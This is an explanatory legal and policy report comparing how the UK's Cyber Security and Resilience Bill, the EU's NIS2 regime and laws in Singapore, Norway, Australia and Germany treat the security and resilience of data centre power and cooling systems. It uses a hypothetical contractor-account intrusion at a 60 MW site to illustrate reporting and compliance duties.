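Lord Clement-Jones proposed an alternative, under which a company that complied with a recognised standard would have been presumed to meet its duty. His amendment, in the August 14 edition of UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have required the recognised standards to include ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management, and Cyber Essentials Plus, a UK certification scheme. Large operators would probably have welcomed it, since it is easier to show that they hold a certificate than that their measures are proportionate.

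The proposal was riskier for cooling controls because companies can choose which systems an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers. A certificate that includes the office network may leave out the chillers. Clement-Jones anticipated this by limiting the presumption to systems within the standard's scope and letting the regulator rebut it. A company therefore couldn't have used a certificate for its office network to excuse an insecure BMS, though Ofcom would still have had to check what the certificate covered.

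He also proposed an open consultation, normally lasting at least eight weeks, before ministers issued a code, and a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the sector regulators. The new office would have affected data centers in particular, because Ofcom has more experience with telecoms networks than with industrial cooling.

### Ofcom's powers and the fines

In the bill as introduced, the regulator is formally Ofcom and the Secretary of State acting jointly. The UK government calls Ofcom the "operational regulator", meaning it would do the daily work.

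Operators would have three months to register after coming within the rules. They would have to provide a name, a registered or principal office address, directors' names and contact details. The list in the bill as introduced doesn't include each data center's location, its capacity in megawatts, or who controls its cooling. The government may add more categories in secondary legislation, and would need to for the register to help Ofcom choose which sites to inspect.

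Ofcom would have to request any other information it needs. It could require information from an operator or anyone else likely to have it, including companies outside the UK, and could make them create or keep records that they otherwise wouldn't. The power to require records could be one of its most useful over OT, because an old BMS may not record who changed a setting, and Ofcom could require the operator to start recording this. It could also ask a controls vendor for a list of the sites its staff can reach remotely. According to the government, Ofcom could also enter premises, inspect equipment, interview staff and order interim security measures.

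An operator could be fined up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for failing to meet the security duty, report an incident, notify an affected customer or answer an information request. The maximum for failing to register, or failing to copy a report to the NCSC, is the greater of £10 million or 2%. For any company with turnover above £425 million, which probably includes the big international operators, 4% is more than £17 million.

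Actual fines should be much smaller. The regulator would have to consider the impact of the failure, what the company did to put it right and the company's previous record. Future regulations under clause 29 could allow penalties of up to 10% of turnover, so a rule requiring spare cooling might eventually carry a higher maximum penalty than the basic security duty.

The fines would apply to companies, but Baroness Morgan of Cotes and Baroness Kidron proposed personal penalties for senior executives whose neglect led to a failure. Such penalties could have led boards to give more attention to building controls, which often belong to a facilities department with little influence over security spending. Ofcom could also charge operators for the cost of regulating them.

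### Contractors and controls vendors

Many attacks on OT would involve a third party, such as a maintenance contractor or the maker of the controls. The operator has to manage that risk as part of its own duty. The bill could also regulate the supplier directly in three ways, but none fits a cooling contractor perfectly.

The contractor might be a "managed service provider", which would have to secure its own systems and report incidents to the Information Commission, the successor to the Information Commissioner's Office. The bill defines a managed service as the ongoing management of a customer's "information technology systems" by someone who connects to or has access to the customer's network. A company that administers BMS software remotely could meet this definition. One that mainly repairs chillers and uses the BMS only to read fault codes probably wouldn't. The rules also exclude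 small companies, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, and local maintenance firms are often that small.

The regulator could instead designate a vendor as a "critical supplier", but only if the vendor supplies the operator directly and relies on information systems to do so. The regulator must also conclude that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt essential services, and that the disruption would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on everyday life. Before deciding, it must consider whether the operator could find another supplier and whether the operator's own duties are enough to control the risk. It must also consult other regulators where relevant and let the vendor respond.

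The best candidate for a critical supplier would be a controls company whose remote-support platform connects to hundreds of data centers, since an intruder on that platform could change settings at many of them at once. A company that sells controllers but never connects to them is a weaker candidate, even if its products have serious flaws, because the test concerns the systems a vendor uses to supply its customers. Subcontractors don't qualify unless they also supply an operator directly. The manufacturer that serviced the London hospitals' air conditioning was a subcontractor, so that work alone couldn't have made it a critical supplier.

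As introduced, the clause that creates the category of critical suppliers imposes no security duty on them. Ministers would have to create one through regulations under clause 29. Until then, the regulator could demand information from a designated vendor but would have no security standard to enforce against it.

The bill would also regulate "load controllers", companies that send signals to other people's equipment to adjust its electricity use. This could affect data centers that make their batteries available to the grid. A load controller would become an operator of essential services once the equipment it manages reached 300 MW, adding the maximum flow in to the maximum flow out. Batteries that can charge at 150 MW and discharge at 150 MW would therefore meet the threshold. The list of relevant equipment includes battery storage, electric heating and vehicle chargers but not chillers,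 so the ability to turn down cooling, even at dozens of data centers, apparently wouldn't count toward the threshold.

### National security directions and risky vendors

Part 4 of the bill would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies, and to regulators, when a threat to information systems endangers national security. These directions would take priority over other duties. A minister could presumably tell operators to disconnect a compromised vendor's remote-access service immediately, even if Ofcom had not yet decided whether they had breached the general duty. The bill includes inspections and penalties to enforce directions. It also includes restrictions on disclosing them, so customers might never learn why an operator had replaced its controls.

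In August 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the government was considering further measures for the bill, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. The same day, August 25, the government gave the Lords a supplementary memorandum on the bill's delegated powers, according to the UK Parliament record. This suggests that the changes would give ministers powers to act later and wouldn't name banned companies in the Act. It is unclear whether the ban is in the version that returned to MPs in November.

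A purchasing ban would improve power and cooling controls slowly. NIST estimates that OT lasts 10 to 15 years, so an operator that stopped buying from a vendor in 2027 could still be running that vendor's controllers in 2040. To remove them sooner, ministers would need legal authority to order replacements, and operators would need time to schedule the outages. Such an order might be justified for a controller with an outside connection that the operator can't turn off, but a ban on new purchases is probably enough for a controller with no outside connection.

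Peers also proposed emergency powers to shut down data centers during an AI emergency, which would do nothing to protect their cooling.

### The 60 MW site under the bill

In the hypothetical incident, an intruder uses a cooling contractor's account to overheat one of four halls, and tenants lose service there for 90 minutes. If the bill were in force, it would clearly cover the site, because 60 MW is far above the 1 MW threshold under either description of rated IT load.

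Ofcom would have to ask whether the operator's precautions were appropriate and proportionate, because the outage alone wouldn't prove that the operator had broken the law. It would ask whether the contractor's account needed more than a password, whether it could change settings or only read them, and whether anyone received an alert when the settings changed. It might also ask why the chillers' own controllers accepted a dangerous set point. Similar questions appear in NPSA's voluntary guidance, but under the bill a bad answer could lead to an enforcement order or a fine.

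Whether the operator had to report the incident would depend on how "significant" is defined, and that definition is missing. The operator could argue that a 90-minute interruption to a quarter of one site was minor. That argument would be weaker if the tenants included a hospital or a payments company, and weaker still if the intruder could have used the same account to overheat the other three halls, because the incident "could have had" four times the impact. An operator that had limited the account to one hall would find it easier to defend both its security and a decision not to report.

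Suppose staff discover the outage at 2 p.m. on a Monday and the incident is significant. The initial notification would be due by 2 p.m. on Tuesday and the full one by 2 p.m. on Thursday. Both deadlines would probably run from the discovery of the outage, even if staff didn't find the intruder until Wednesday, because a serious interruption to service is reportable whatever its cause. In the first report, staff could simply state that a hall had overheated.

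The contractor might have to report separately to the Information Commission if it was large enough and its work counted as managing IT systems. Otherwise, the operator could hold it responsible mainly through their contract. A cloud company renting space in the hall might also have to report its own outage and identify the data center's incident as the cause. The operator's formal notice to its tenants wouldn't be due until after the full notification, so tenants might receive it on Thursday afternoon, three days after their servers went down.

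## What does the EU's NIS2 directive require for power and cooling?

Data center operators in most of the European Union already have legal duties similar to those in the UK's bill. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, requires organisations in 18 sectors to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. It goes further than the UK's bill on power and cooling because it requires operators to prepare for breakdowns and bad weather as well as attacks. But it leaves most technical choices to the operator, and its data center rules don't cover companies that run data centers only for themselves.

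A directive takes effect through laws that each member state passes, a step called transposition, while an EU regulation applies directly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) adds detailed requirements for data centers, cloud companies and several other types of digital business, and its annex contains most of the rules that matter for chillers and generators.

The UK wrote its NIS Regulations 2018 to implement an older EU directive, which NIS2 replaced after the UK had left the EU. The UK and EU rules therefore share many definitions, but the EU has since changed some of them in ways that affect cooling.

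### Which operators NIS2 covers

NIS2 lists data center service providers under digital infrastructure, one of its "sectors of high criticality". It defines the service as covering structures for housing, connecting and operating IT and network equipment, "together with all the facilities and infrastructures for power distribution and environmental control". Switchgear and chillers are therefore part of the service, as they would be under the UK's bill.

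Unlike the UK's size rule, NIS2's has no threshold in megawatts. NIS2 generally covers organisations that are at least medium-sized under a 2003 Commission recommendation, meaning that they have 50 or more staff, or that their turnover and balance sheet total both exceed €10 million. The financial test often matters more for data centers, which can earn a lot with few staff. An operator with 30 staff, €20 million in turnover and €100 million in buildings and equipment would qualify. A small subsidiary usually counts as part of its group, though member states can make exceptions for one that runs its systems and services independently.

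NIS2's coverage can be odd because it measures the company and not the site. It would usually exclude an independent firm with ten staff, €4 million in turnover and a 2 MW site, which the UK's bill would cover. A big telecoms company that rents out 0.3 MW of racks would fall under NIS2 but not the UK's bill. Neither company size nor site capacity shows who depends on the site. NIS2 partly corrects for this by covering smaller operators in special cases, such as when a failure could significantly affect public safety or health. Baroness Kidron's amendment to the UK's bill had a similar aim.

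Large data center operators are "essential entities" and medium-sized ones are normally "important entities". An operator is large if it has at least 250 staff, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. Both groups have the same security duties, but authorities can audit essential entities regularly and check them at random. They act against an important entity only when they have evidence or an indication that it isn't complying, so a medium-sized operator's badly protected BMS could go unnoticed until something went wrong.

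The supervising authority may also be in a different country from the data center. Under NIS2, jurisdiction over a data center operator belongs to the member state where the operator mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions. A company that takes them in Amsterdam answers to the Dutch authorities for its chillers in Milan. The Dutch authorities can ask their Italian counterparts to inspect the site, and the Italians can refuse only on limited grounds. This arrangement makes more sense for cloud software, which is much the same everywhere, than for cooling, which varies from building to building.

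### In-house data centers

The exclusion for in-house data centers is in recital 35, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the directive's articles. Under the recital, a company that owns and runs a data center purely for its own use isn't providing a "data centre service". A recital can guide how a law is interpreted but can't create an exemption by itself, and the formal definition doesn't repeat the exclusion. Courts would probably still exclude in-house data centers, since a company that houses only its own servers isn't obviously providing a service to anyone.

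The exclusion has no upper size limit, so it can apply even to large AI campuses that developers run for themselves. The UK's bill, by contrast, would cover enterprise sites of 10 MW or more.

The exclusion's boundaries are unclear. NIS2 treats each legal person as a separate entity, so a subsidiary that runs a data center for its parent company is arguably serving somebody else. A company that operates a rented building doesn't own it. Read literally, the exclusion covers neither, but the legislators probably didn't want to regulate every corporate group that keeps its servers in a separate subsidiary.

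Many in-house data centers are still subject to security duties because Article 21, the main security duty, covers the systems that organisations in any listed sector use for their operations or services. A hospital must protect its own server rooms because it is a healthcare provider, and a cloud company must protect its own data centers because it provides cloud services. The Commission's detailed regulation applies to the cloud company but not to the hospital, which has only the general duty. Banks follow a separate EU law on digital resilience in finance. The exclusion therefore matters most for companies outside the listed sectors, such as a chain of clothes shops.

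### A duty that includes heat and breakdowns

NIS2 defines a network and information system in nearly the same way as the UK's NIS Regulations, so its security duty also covers the controllers for power and cooling.

NIS2 defines security more broadly than the UK does. The UK's definition refers to an "action", while NIS2's refers to "any event", which clearly includes a heatwave.

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to these systems and to prevent or limit the effects of incidents on customers. The directive also requires an "all-hazards approach" that protects the systems' physical environment. Its examples of hazards include fire, flood, power failure, human error and natural phenomena. If servers shut down because a worn compressor fails on a hot day, an EU operator can't use the absence of an attack on the controller as a defense.

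The article lists ten kinds of measures that every organisation must take. Business continuity, supply chain security, access control and secure maintenance are the most relevant to power and cooling. Whether the measures are proportionate depends on their cost, the organisation's size, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their effects on society. A colocation operator that knows its tenants run hospitals should therefore do more than an operator of the same size whose tenants run video games.

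### What the annex requires for power, cooling and physical access

Point 13 of the regulation's annex covers environmental and physical security. It begins with "supporting utilities", which include electricity, telecommunications, water, ventilation and air conditioning. Operators must prevent utility failures from damaging their systems or interrupting their operations.

No operator can prevent every interruption, so this requirement is stricter than it can be in practice. The European Commission softened the more specific list below it with the words "where appropriate". On that basis, operators must:

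- protect their facilities from power cuts and other utility failures
- consider redundancy in their utilities
- protect electricity and telecommunications services from damage and interception
- monitor those services and alert the right people to abnormal events
- sign contracts for emergency supplies, such as generator fuel
- maintain, monitor and test the supplies their service needs, particularly electricity and the control of temperature and humidity

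They must also test and review these protections regularly, and after significant incidents.

The list has no numbers, so an operator decides how long its generators should run, how many spare chillers to install and how hot a hall may become. It must monitor environmental conditions against minimum and maximum thresholds, but it sets those thresholds itself. The advice on cooling is especially weak. In a recital, the Commission says that data centers "could consider" air conditioning that is adequate, continuous and redundant.

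This flexibility makes sense because cooling needs vary. A hall of liquid-cooled AI chips may need no chillers on most days, while an older hall of air-cooled servers may depend on them all summer, so one rule for both would be wasteful or inadequate. But an operator could design its cooling for outdoor temperatures up to 38°C and call that appropriate. The annex specifies no temperature, so an inspector who disagreed would have to argue from the local climate and the likely harm.

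If an operator decides that a measure required "where appropriate" is inappropriate, inapplicable or infeasible, it must document its reasons in a way that others can understand. A site without spare cooling should therefore have a written explanation that an inspector can ask to see. This may be the most useful part of the regulation for cooling, because it is much easier to challenge a bad reason than to prove that a general duty required a second chiller.

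The annex next requires operators to prevent or reduce the consequences of natural disasters and other physical and environmental threats, whether deliberate or not. The specific measures again apply "where appropriate" and depend on the operator's risk assessment.

The rules on physical access are firmer, because the list of measures isn't qualified by "where appropriate". Operators must use security perimeters to protect the areas that contain their systems and "other associated assets". They must also control entry, secure their rooms and facilities, and continuously monitor the premises for intruders. Generators and chillers are presumably associated assets, even when they are in a yard or on a roof. The operator still decides where each perimeter goes. British security agencies give similar advice on access, but data centers in the UK don't have to follow it.

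### Who can change the cooling settings

Point 13 of the annex covers the supply of power and cooling but doesn't mention the BMS. The rules on who can log in to the controls are elsewhere in the annex. They apply to network and information systems generally, and several would directly affect a cooling contractor's account.

An operator must give users only the access they need, keep a register of access rights, and limit the scope and duration of suppliers' access. It must link each user's identity to one person, and can allow shared accounts only if they are necessary for business or operational reasons and explicitly approved. It must use multi-factor authentication "where appropriate", depending on how it has classified the system. In a recital on network security, the European Commission describes letting service providers connect only after a request and for a set time, "such as the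 duration of a maintenance operation".

These rules would prevent many simple attacks. An operator would struggle to justify a permanent contractor account that can change every hall's settings. It would also struggle to justify leaving the factory password on a chiller controller, because operators must require users to change their credentials at first use.

Other rules suit office computers better than OT. Operators must block users after a set number of failed logins and end inactive sessions after a set time. On a BMS, either could lock staff out during a cooling emergency. A controller from 2011 may also be unable to recognise individual users. The usual solution is to add a modern gateway that identifies each person, and to have the old controller accept connections only from that gateway. The operator would also need an emergency login or local manual controls.

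The operator must keep a complete inventory of the systems and other assets that support its services, since it can't protect equipment it doesn't know about. For OT, this is difficult because a site may have controllers from several decades and several contractors.

### Suppliers and contractors

NIS2 makes supply chain security part of the operator's duty. When choosing security measures, an operator must consider each direct supplier's specific vulnerabilities, product quality, cybersecurity and secure development procedures. The Commission also expects operators to put security clauses in their supplier contracts.

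The duty mainly covers direct suppliers. The European Parliament and Council say only that organisations "could consider" risks from suppliers further down the chain. At the London hospitals, the air conditioning's manufacturer worked as a subcontractor. An EU operator with a similar arrangement would have to assess the contractor, but it is unclear whether it would also have to assess the manufacturer, whose technicians handled the equipment. The access rules help to fill this gap because they apply to anyone who logs in.

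A contractor may have its own duties as a "managed service provider". NIS2's definition includes companies that install, operate or maintain network and information systems for others, on site or remotely. This looks wider than the UK bill's definition, which covers the ongoing management of "information technology systems". A BMS is a network and information system, so a company that maintains one could qualify if it is at least medium-sized, but a firm that only replaces compressors probably wouldn't.

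### ENISA's guidance and OT

The *Technical Implementation Guidance* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains how to apply the regulation. It follows the annex's 13 themes and maps the requirements to European and international standards and to national frameworks. The guidance is not legally binding, and companies can still use the tools that their own governments provide.

OT isn't one of the 13 themes, so an operator has to work out for itself how general guidance on access control, asset management and physical security applies to a chiller or a protective relay. The standards that the Commission names as examples in the regulation also focus on other areas, namely information security, electronic trust services and cloud computing. They don't include IEC 62443, the main international series on the security of industrial control systems. An operator could still cite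 IEC 62443 in its defence, since Article 21 refers to relevant international standards in general. ENISA calls the guidance a "living document", so it could add a section on OT without any change in the law.

### When an incident is significant

NIS2 requires organisations to report incidents that cause, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The European Commission has replaced this vague test with specific ones for data centers. An incident is significant if any of the following is true:

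- a data center service at one of the operator's sites is completely unavailable, for any length of time
- the service has limited availability for more than one hour
- a suspected malicious act compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data related to the service
- someone compromises physical access to a data center

The regulation also sets general tests for all the digital businesses it covers. One is a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Others cover stolen trade secrets, deaths, serious harm to health, and malicious access that could cause severe disruption. Under most of these tests, an incident counts if it causes the harm or is capable of causing it. Planned maintenance is exempt.

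The one-hour test for data centers is strict because it has no minimum number of customers. A 70-minute cooling failure in one small hall would probably have to be reported. A cloud company with limited availability for an hour has to report it only if it affects more than 5% of the company's EU users or more than one million of them, whichever is smaller.

For shorter outages, the duty to report depends on what counts as "completely unavailable". Suppose a chiller fault shuts down one of four halls for 40 minutes. This could count as a complete outage, because tenants in that hall have lost all service, or as limited availability for less than an hour, with no duty to report, because most of the site is still working. The regulation's wording, "a data centre service of a data centre", supports either reading.

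The test on data could cover changes to cooling controls that cause no outage. A temperature set point is data that a controller processes to provide the service, so an intruder who changes one has arguably compromised the integrity of that data. The physical access test, read literally, might include a trespasser who climbs the fence and leaves without touching anything. Operators will probably want to report only intruders who get near equipment, and the authorities may have to decide which intrusions must be reported.

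The table applies NIS2 to the same events as the earlier table on the UK's bill.

| Event | Does the security duty cover the cause? | Must the operator report it? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes BMS settings and a hall overheats | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder gets into the BMS, but staff remove them before they change anything | Yes | Yes, if the access could have caused severe disruption |
| A bad software update stops the generator controls during a power cut | Yes | Yes, if service stops completely or is limited for more than an hour |
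| A worn compressor fails in a heatwave and a hall overheats | Yes | Yes, on the same conditions |
| A worn compressor fails and the spare takes over | Yes | No, but it may report voluntarily |

Under the EU rules, reporting a near miss is optional if, for example, a spare compressor takes over and the service continues, because nothing has compromised the service. But the operator must report an intruder in the controls, even if no server stopped. The Commission specifically mentions attackers who establish themselves in a system to disrupt it later. The distinction between these two cases is sensible, and the UK could adopt it when it defines a significant incident.

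### Reports, fines and managers' liability

An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and say whether it suspects a malicious act. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, with an initial assessment of the severity and impact. A final report on the likely cause and the remedies is due within a month of that notification. If the incident is still going on by then, the operator must send a progress report, followed by the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

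Both early deadlines start when the operator, after an initial assessment, has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. The reports go to the national computer emergency team or the supervising authority. Where possible, the recipient should respond within 24 hours of the early warning, with advice if the operator asks for it. Where appropriate, the operator must also tell affected customers "without undue delay", and can do so before sending the full notification.

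National law must set a maximum fine for breaking the security or reporting rules. For essential entities, this maximum must be at least the higher of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. For important entities, it must be at least the higher of €7 million or 1.4%. The UK's bill has a higher maximum, at £17 million or 4%.

NIS2 is stricter about the people in charge than the UK's bill as introduced. It requires an organisation's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training, and members can be liable if the organisation breaks the security duty. If an essential entity ignores an authority's orders, the authority can ask for a temporary ban on its chief executive, but only as a last resort. A board can therefore no longer leave the BMS entirely to the facilities department, because it is responsible if it approves a security plan that omits the cooling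 controls.

### The Critical Entities Resilience Directive and sabotage

On the same day as NIS2, the EU adopted a companion law on physical resilience, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (Directive 2022/2557). It requires member states to identify organisations that provide critical services in sectors such as energy, transport and digital infrastructure. In most sectors, those organisations must assess all relevant risks, including terrorism and natural disasters, at least every four years. They must also protect their premises, write a resilience plan and report serious disruptions.

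Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure, including data centers, from these duties. The legislators considered NIS2's requirements "at least equivalent" and wanted to avoid making companies do the same work twice.

NIS2 and its companion directive are roughly equivalent on fences, entry controls and monitoring, but they differ in several ways that matter for sabotage. NIS2 requires an all-hazards risk assessment but not a separate resilience plan, and it doesn't specifically require operators to assess terrorism or their dependence on other sectors. The companion directive also requires member states to set conditions under which critical organisations can request official background checks, including criminal records, on people with direct or remote access to their premises or control systems. An energy company could use this route to check a contractor who can log in to its controls. The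 Commission's regulation requires a data center operator to try to verify backgrounds, but neither directive gives the operator an equivalent right to ask the state for help.

The gap is fairly narrow. Pool Re, the British terrorism reinsurer, expects an attack on a data center to use crude means such as fire or a vehicle. An EU operator already has to consider both when it designs its perimeter. But it may have no plan for losing several large transformers at once, and replacing them can take a long time. The companion directive wouldn't require the operator to keep spares either, but the operator would at least have to decide, in a mandatory plan, how to restore service without them.

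Member states should still identify critical data center operators. Like the UK's designation, identification can bring government support, such as advice, training and exercises. It also makes the operator an essential entity under NIS2 whatever its size, so a small operator can come under binding rules. Member states may add stricter national duties.

On April 29, 2026, the Commission took seven member states to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to write the companion directive into national law, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU*. The seven were Bulgaria, Spain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden.

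### Transposition and the 2026 amendments

Member states had until October 17, 2024, to transpose NIS2. Few met the deadline, but most have since transposed it. The Commission sent formal notices to Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands in November 2024 and reasoned opinions, the last formal warning, in May 2025, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*. It took all four to court in July 2026, according to CDE Almería's *The Commission is taking Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands* (2026). The Commission asked for a lump sum and daily penalties against each country until it complied, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*.

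The Dutch law came into force on August 15, 2026, according to Skipr's *Langverwachte Cyberbeveiligingswet nu van kracht* (2026). Ireland still had no equivalent law nine days later. The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) put the possible lump-sum penalty at €2.8 million. That is small for a national government, so the daily fines would presumably put more pressure on Ireland.

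The Irish delay could affect data centers in other countries. The country where a data center operator mainly takes its security decisions is responsible for supervising its sites across the EU. For many American technology companies, that could be Ireland, where they have their European headquarters. The Commission's regulation applies directly in Ireland, but authorities need a national law to inspect sites and impose fines under NIS2. Until Ireland passes one, operators under its supervision have detailed rules to follow, but probably no authority has full powers to enforce them.

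NIS2 sets a minimum, and member states can go further when they transpose it into national law, so the law varies by country. Germany, for example, has its own size thresholds for data centers.

On January 20, 2026, the Commission proposed targeted amendments to NIS2 as part of a wider cybersecurity package, saying they were meant to make the law clearer, according to Cork Safety Alerts. The Parliament and Council would have to adopt them, and member states would then need time to change their laws, so operators should plan around the current text. The Commission must also review NIS2 by October 17, 2027, including whether its size rule and list of sectors still make sense. That would be a natural time to reconsider whether staff numbers and turnover are good measures of a data center's importance.

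### The 60 MW site under NIS2

Suppose the hypothetical colocation site is in an EU country that has transposed NIS2. At an assumed rent of €100 per kilowatt a month, a full 60 MW site would earn €72 million a year. The building and equipment would almost certainly be worth more than €43 million. The operator would therefore be a large company and an essential entity, even with only 40 employees.

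The intruder uses a cooling contractor's account to overheat one of the four halls, and the tenants lose service for 90 minutes. The operator has to report this for several independent reasons. Service was at least limited for more than an hour, the intruder maliciously changed the cooling data, and the access could have caused severe disruption. Compensating tenants and paying for repairs might also cost the operator more than €500,000. Under the UK's bill, the operator might be able to argue that losing a quarter of the site for 90 minutes was too minor to report.

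If the outage starts at 2 p.m. on a Monday and staff notice it immediately, they should know by shortly after 3 p.m. that it is significant. The early warning is due by about 3 p.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by about 3 p.m. on Thursday. If staff don't find the intruder until Wednesday, they can report an unexplained cooling failure in the early warning and correct that in the notification. The final report is due a month after the notification.

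The authority could ask clearer questions than Ofcom could under the UK bill's general duty. It could check whether the contractor's account was limited in scope and duration, belonged to one named person, and appeared in the register of access rights. If the account had only a password, the operator would have to explain why multi-factor authentication wasn't appropriate. The operator would also have to show that it monitored the hall's temperature against its own thresholds and that the right staff received the alarm.

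The operator might still have done everything the annex requires if the contractor had a valid, time-limited login for that one hall and an intruder stole it during a maintenance visit. The annex doesn't clearly require the chillers to reject a dangerous set point, although that protection would have stopped this attack even with a stolen login.

The contractor might also have to report if it is at least medium-sized and qualifies as a managed service provider. A cloud company in the overheated hall would have to report if its service was completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if enough of its users had limited service for more than an hour. It might have nothing to report if it had moved its customers' work to another site within half an hour. One change to a cooling setting could therefore lead to three or more reports, possibly to authorities in different countries.

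## Which countries have more specific data center rules?

Singapore and Norway have written security rules specifically for data centers, while Australia and Germany regulate them under broader critical infrastructure laws. Singapore's law is the most explicit about power and cooling, and Norway's covers much smaller sites. Neither law sets a minimum number of spare chillers or a maximum temperature for a data hall.

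### The outages behind Singapore's law

Singapore's Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reported that all MPs supported the bill, although some asked whether it would drive investment to rival countries in the region. The bill takes effect on a date the minister chooses, and existing operators then have six months to apply for a licence.

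Singapore's digital ministry gave its reasons in a press release, MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), which describes three outages:

- In February 2023, a surge in the utility power supply tripped a data center's cooling systems. Government bodies and other organisations lost a cloud service for several hours.
- In October 2023, a data center's cooling system failed and disrupted major banks' online services for more than 12 hours. About 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions failed, as did more than 810,000 attempts to access the services.
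- In September 2024, a data center fire affected cloud services that online shops and other digital platforms relied on.

MDDI doesn't attribute any of these to an attacker. Singapore already had a Cybersecurity Act, but a worn-out chiller isn't ordinarily a cybersecurity problem, so the ministry wanted the new law to cover technical failures, power and cooling problems, and fires. By contrast, the security duty in the UK's bill probably doesn't cover a compressor that wears out.

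### Which sites the rules cover

The table compares Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026), as the government introduced it in September, with Norway's data center regulation, *Forskrift om datasenter* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2024). The Norwegian regulation came into force on January 1, 2025, along with a new Electronic Communications Act.

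| | Singapore | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold for security duties | 10 MW | 0.5 MW |
| In-house data centers | Exempt from the security duties | Covered |
| Permission to operate | Licence | None, but operators must register |
| Regulator | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) |
| Highest fine on a company | S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher | 5% of turnover |

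Singapore measures a data center by its design capacity, the most power it could supply to computing equipment, so a half-empty site counts at its full size. This avoids the confusion over the UK's threshold. About two-thirds of Singapore's roughly 70 data centers meet the new law's thresholds, according to Lee. Large cloud companies also need a licence if they earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore.

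Under the Singaporean bill, a company that runs a data center only for itself has no security duties, however large the site. If the site is 3 MW or larger, the company does need a second type of licence, which covers energy efficiency. Singapore could therefore penalise the company for wasting electricity on cooling, but the bill would not let it penalise poor security, even if an intruder could easily switch the cooling off.

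In Norway, a data center operator is anyone who sells data center services or runs a site above the threshold, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A company that trains AI models at its own site above the threshold would therefore have the same duties as a colocation operator. Nkom can also order an especially important operator below the threshold to register. Some Norwegian data centers also fall under the country's Security Act, according to the Norwegian Government's *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway*.

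Australian law focuses more on a data center's customers. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers data storage and processing as one of several sectors. CISC's *SOCI Act 2018*, a guide from the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, explains that companies responsible for critical infrastructure must notify an outside provider if it holds business critical data for that infrastructure. A data center operator can learn from such a notice that a power company depends on it.

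Germany counts colocation, which it calls "housing", as a critical service, but only facilities above a threshold are critical infrastructure, according to *Information Technology and Telecommunications KRITIS sector* from the federal cybersecurity office (BSI). German thresholds are usually based on a facility that supplies 500,000 people, and the interior ministry kept that starting point in its draft regulation of May 2026, *Referentenentwurf*. A waterworks can estimate how many people drink its water, but a colocation operator's tenants may serve anywhere from ten people to ten million. Any threshold for a colocation building therefore has to use a substitute, such as electrical capacity, and someone has to decide how much capacity corresponds to 500,000 people.

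The choice is contentious. The business security association VSW-Bundesverband argued for a lower housing threshold in *Verordnung zur Bestimmung kritischer Anlagen*, its position paper on the draft. The choice will affect more than physical security, because the new thresholds would also apply to IT security law, as the industry group TeleTrusT (2026) pointed out.

### What the rules require for power and cooling

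Singapore's bill gives a licensed data center operator four duties. It must:

- secure its service, both physically and against cyberattacks
- make unexpected interruptions less likely
- have plans for restoring the service quickly
- report certain cybersecurity incidents and service disruptions to IMDA

The duty to prevent interruptions is the most important one for cooling, because it applies even without an attack or a computer fault.

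The bill is also unusually clear that power and cooling are part of the service. Its explanatory statement lists chillers, cooling towers, water pumps, switchgear, transformers, UPS systems, batteries and backup generators, among other equipment. The building management system isn't on the list, but the bill defines a "computer system" to include operational technology such as programmable logic controllers and SCADA systems. In the UK, lawyers have to work out from three general definitions that power and cooling are part of the service.

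Singapore's definition could matter most in an emergency. If a threat to a major data center service seriously and imminently endangers national security, the economy or public health, a minister can order any person or organisation to help counter it. The order can require information about the design or configuration of any computer system behind the service, so a chiller manufacturer might have to explain how its controller works. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse could face up to ten years in prison.

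The four ordinary duties are much less definite. They apply only "as may be prescribed", so their content depends on later regulations. IMDA can also add codes of practice. According to Lee, officials were still working out the details when the bill passed. Singapore has decided which equipment and kinds of failure the law covers, but not how much protection is enough.

Norway's duties already apply, but the security chapter of its regulation doesn't mention power or cooling. The duties cover both through the definition of a data center service, which included physical security, power and cooling when the government proposed the Act, according to DLA Piper's *Nytt forslag til ekomlov vil innføre vesentlige endringer for datasentervirksomhet i Norge*. Datacenter Forum, an industry news site, also describes the Act as covering power supply, cooling and internal networks but not customers' servers.

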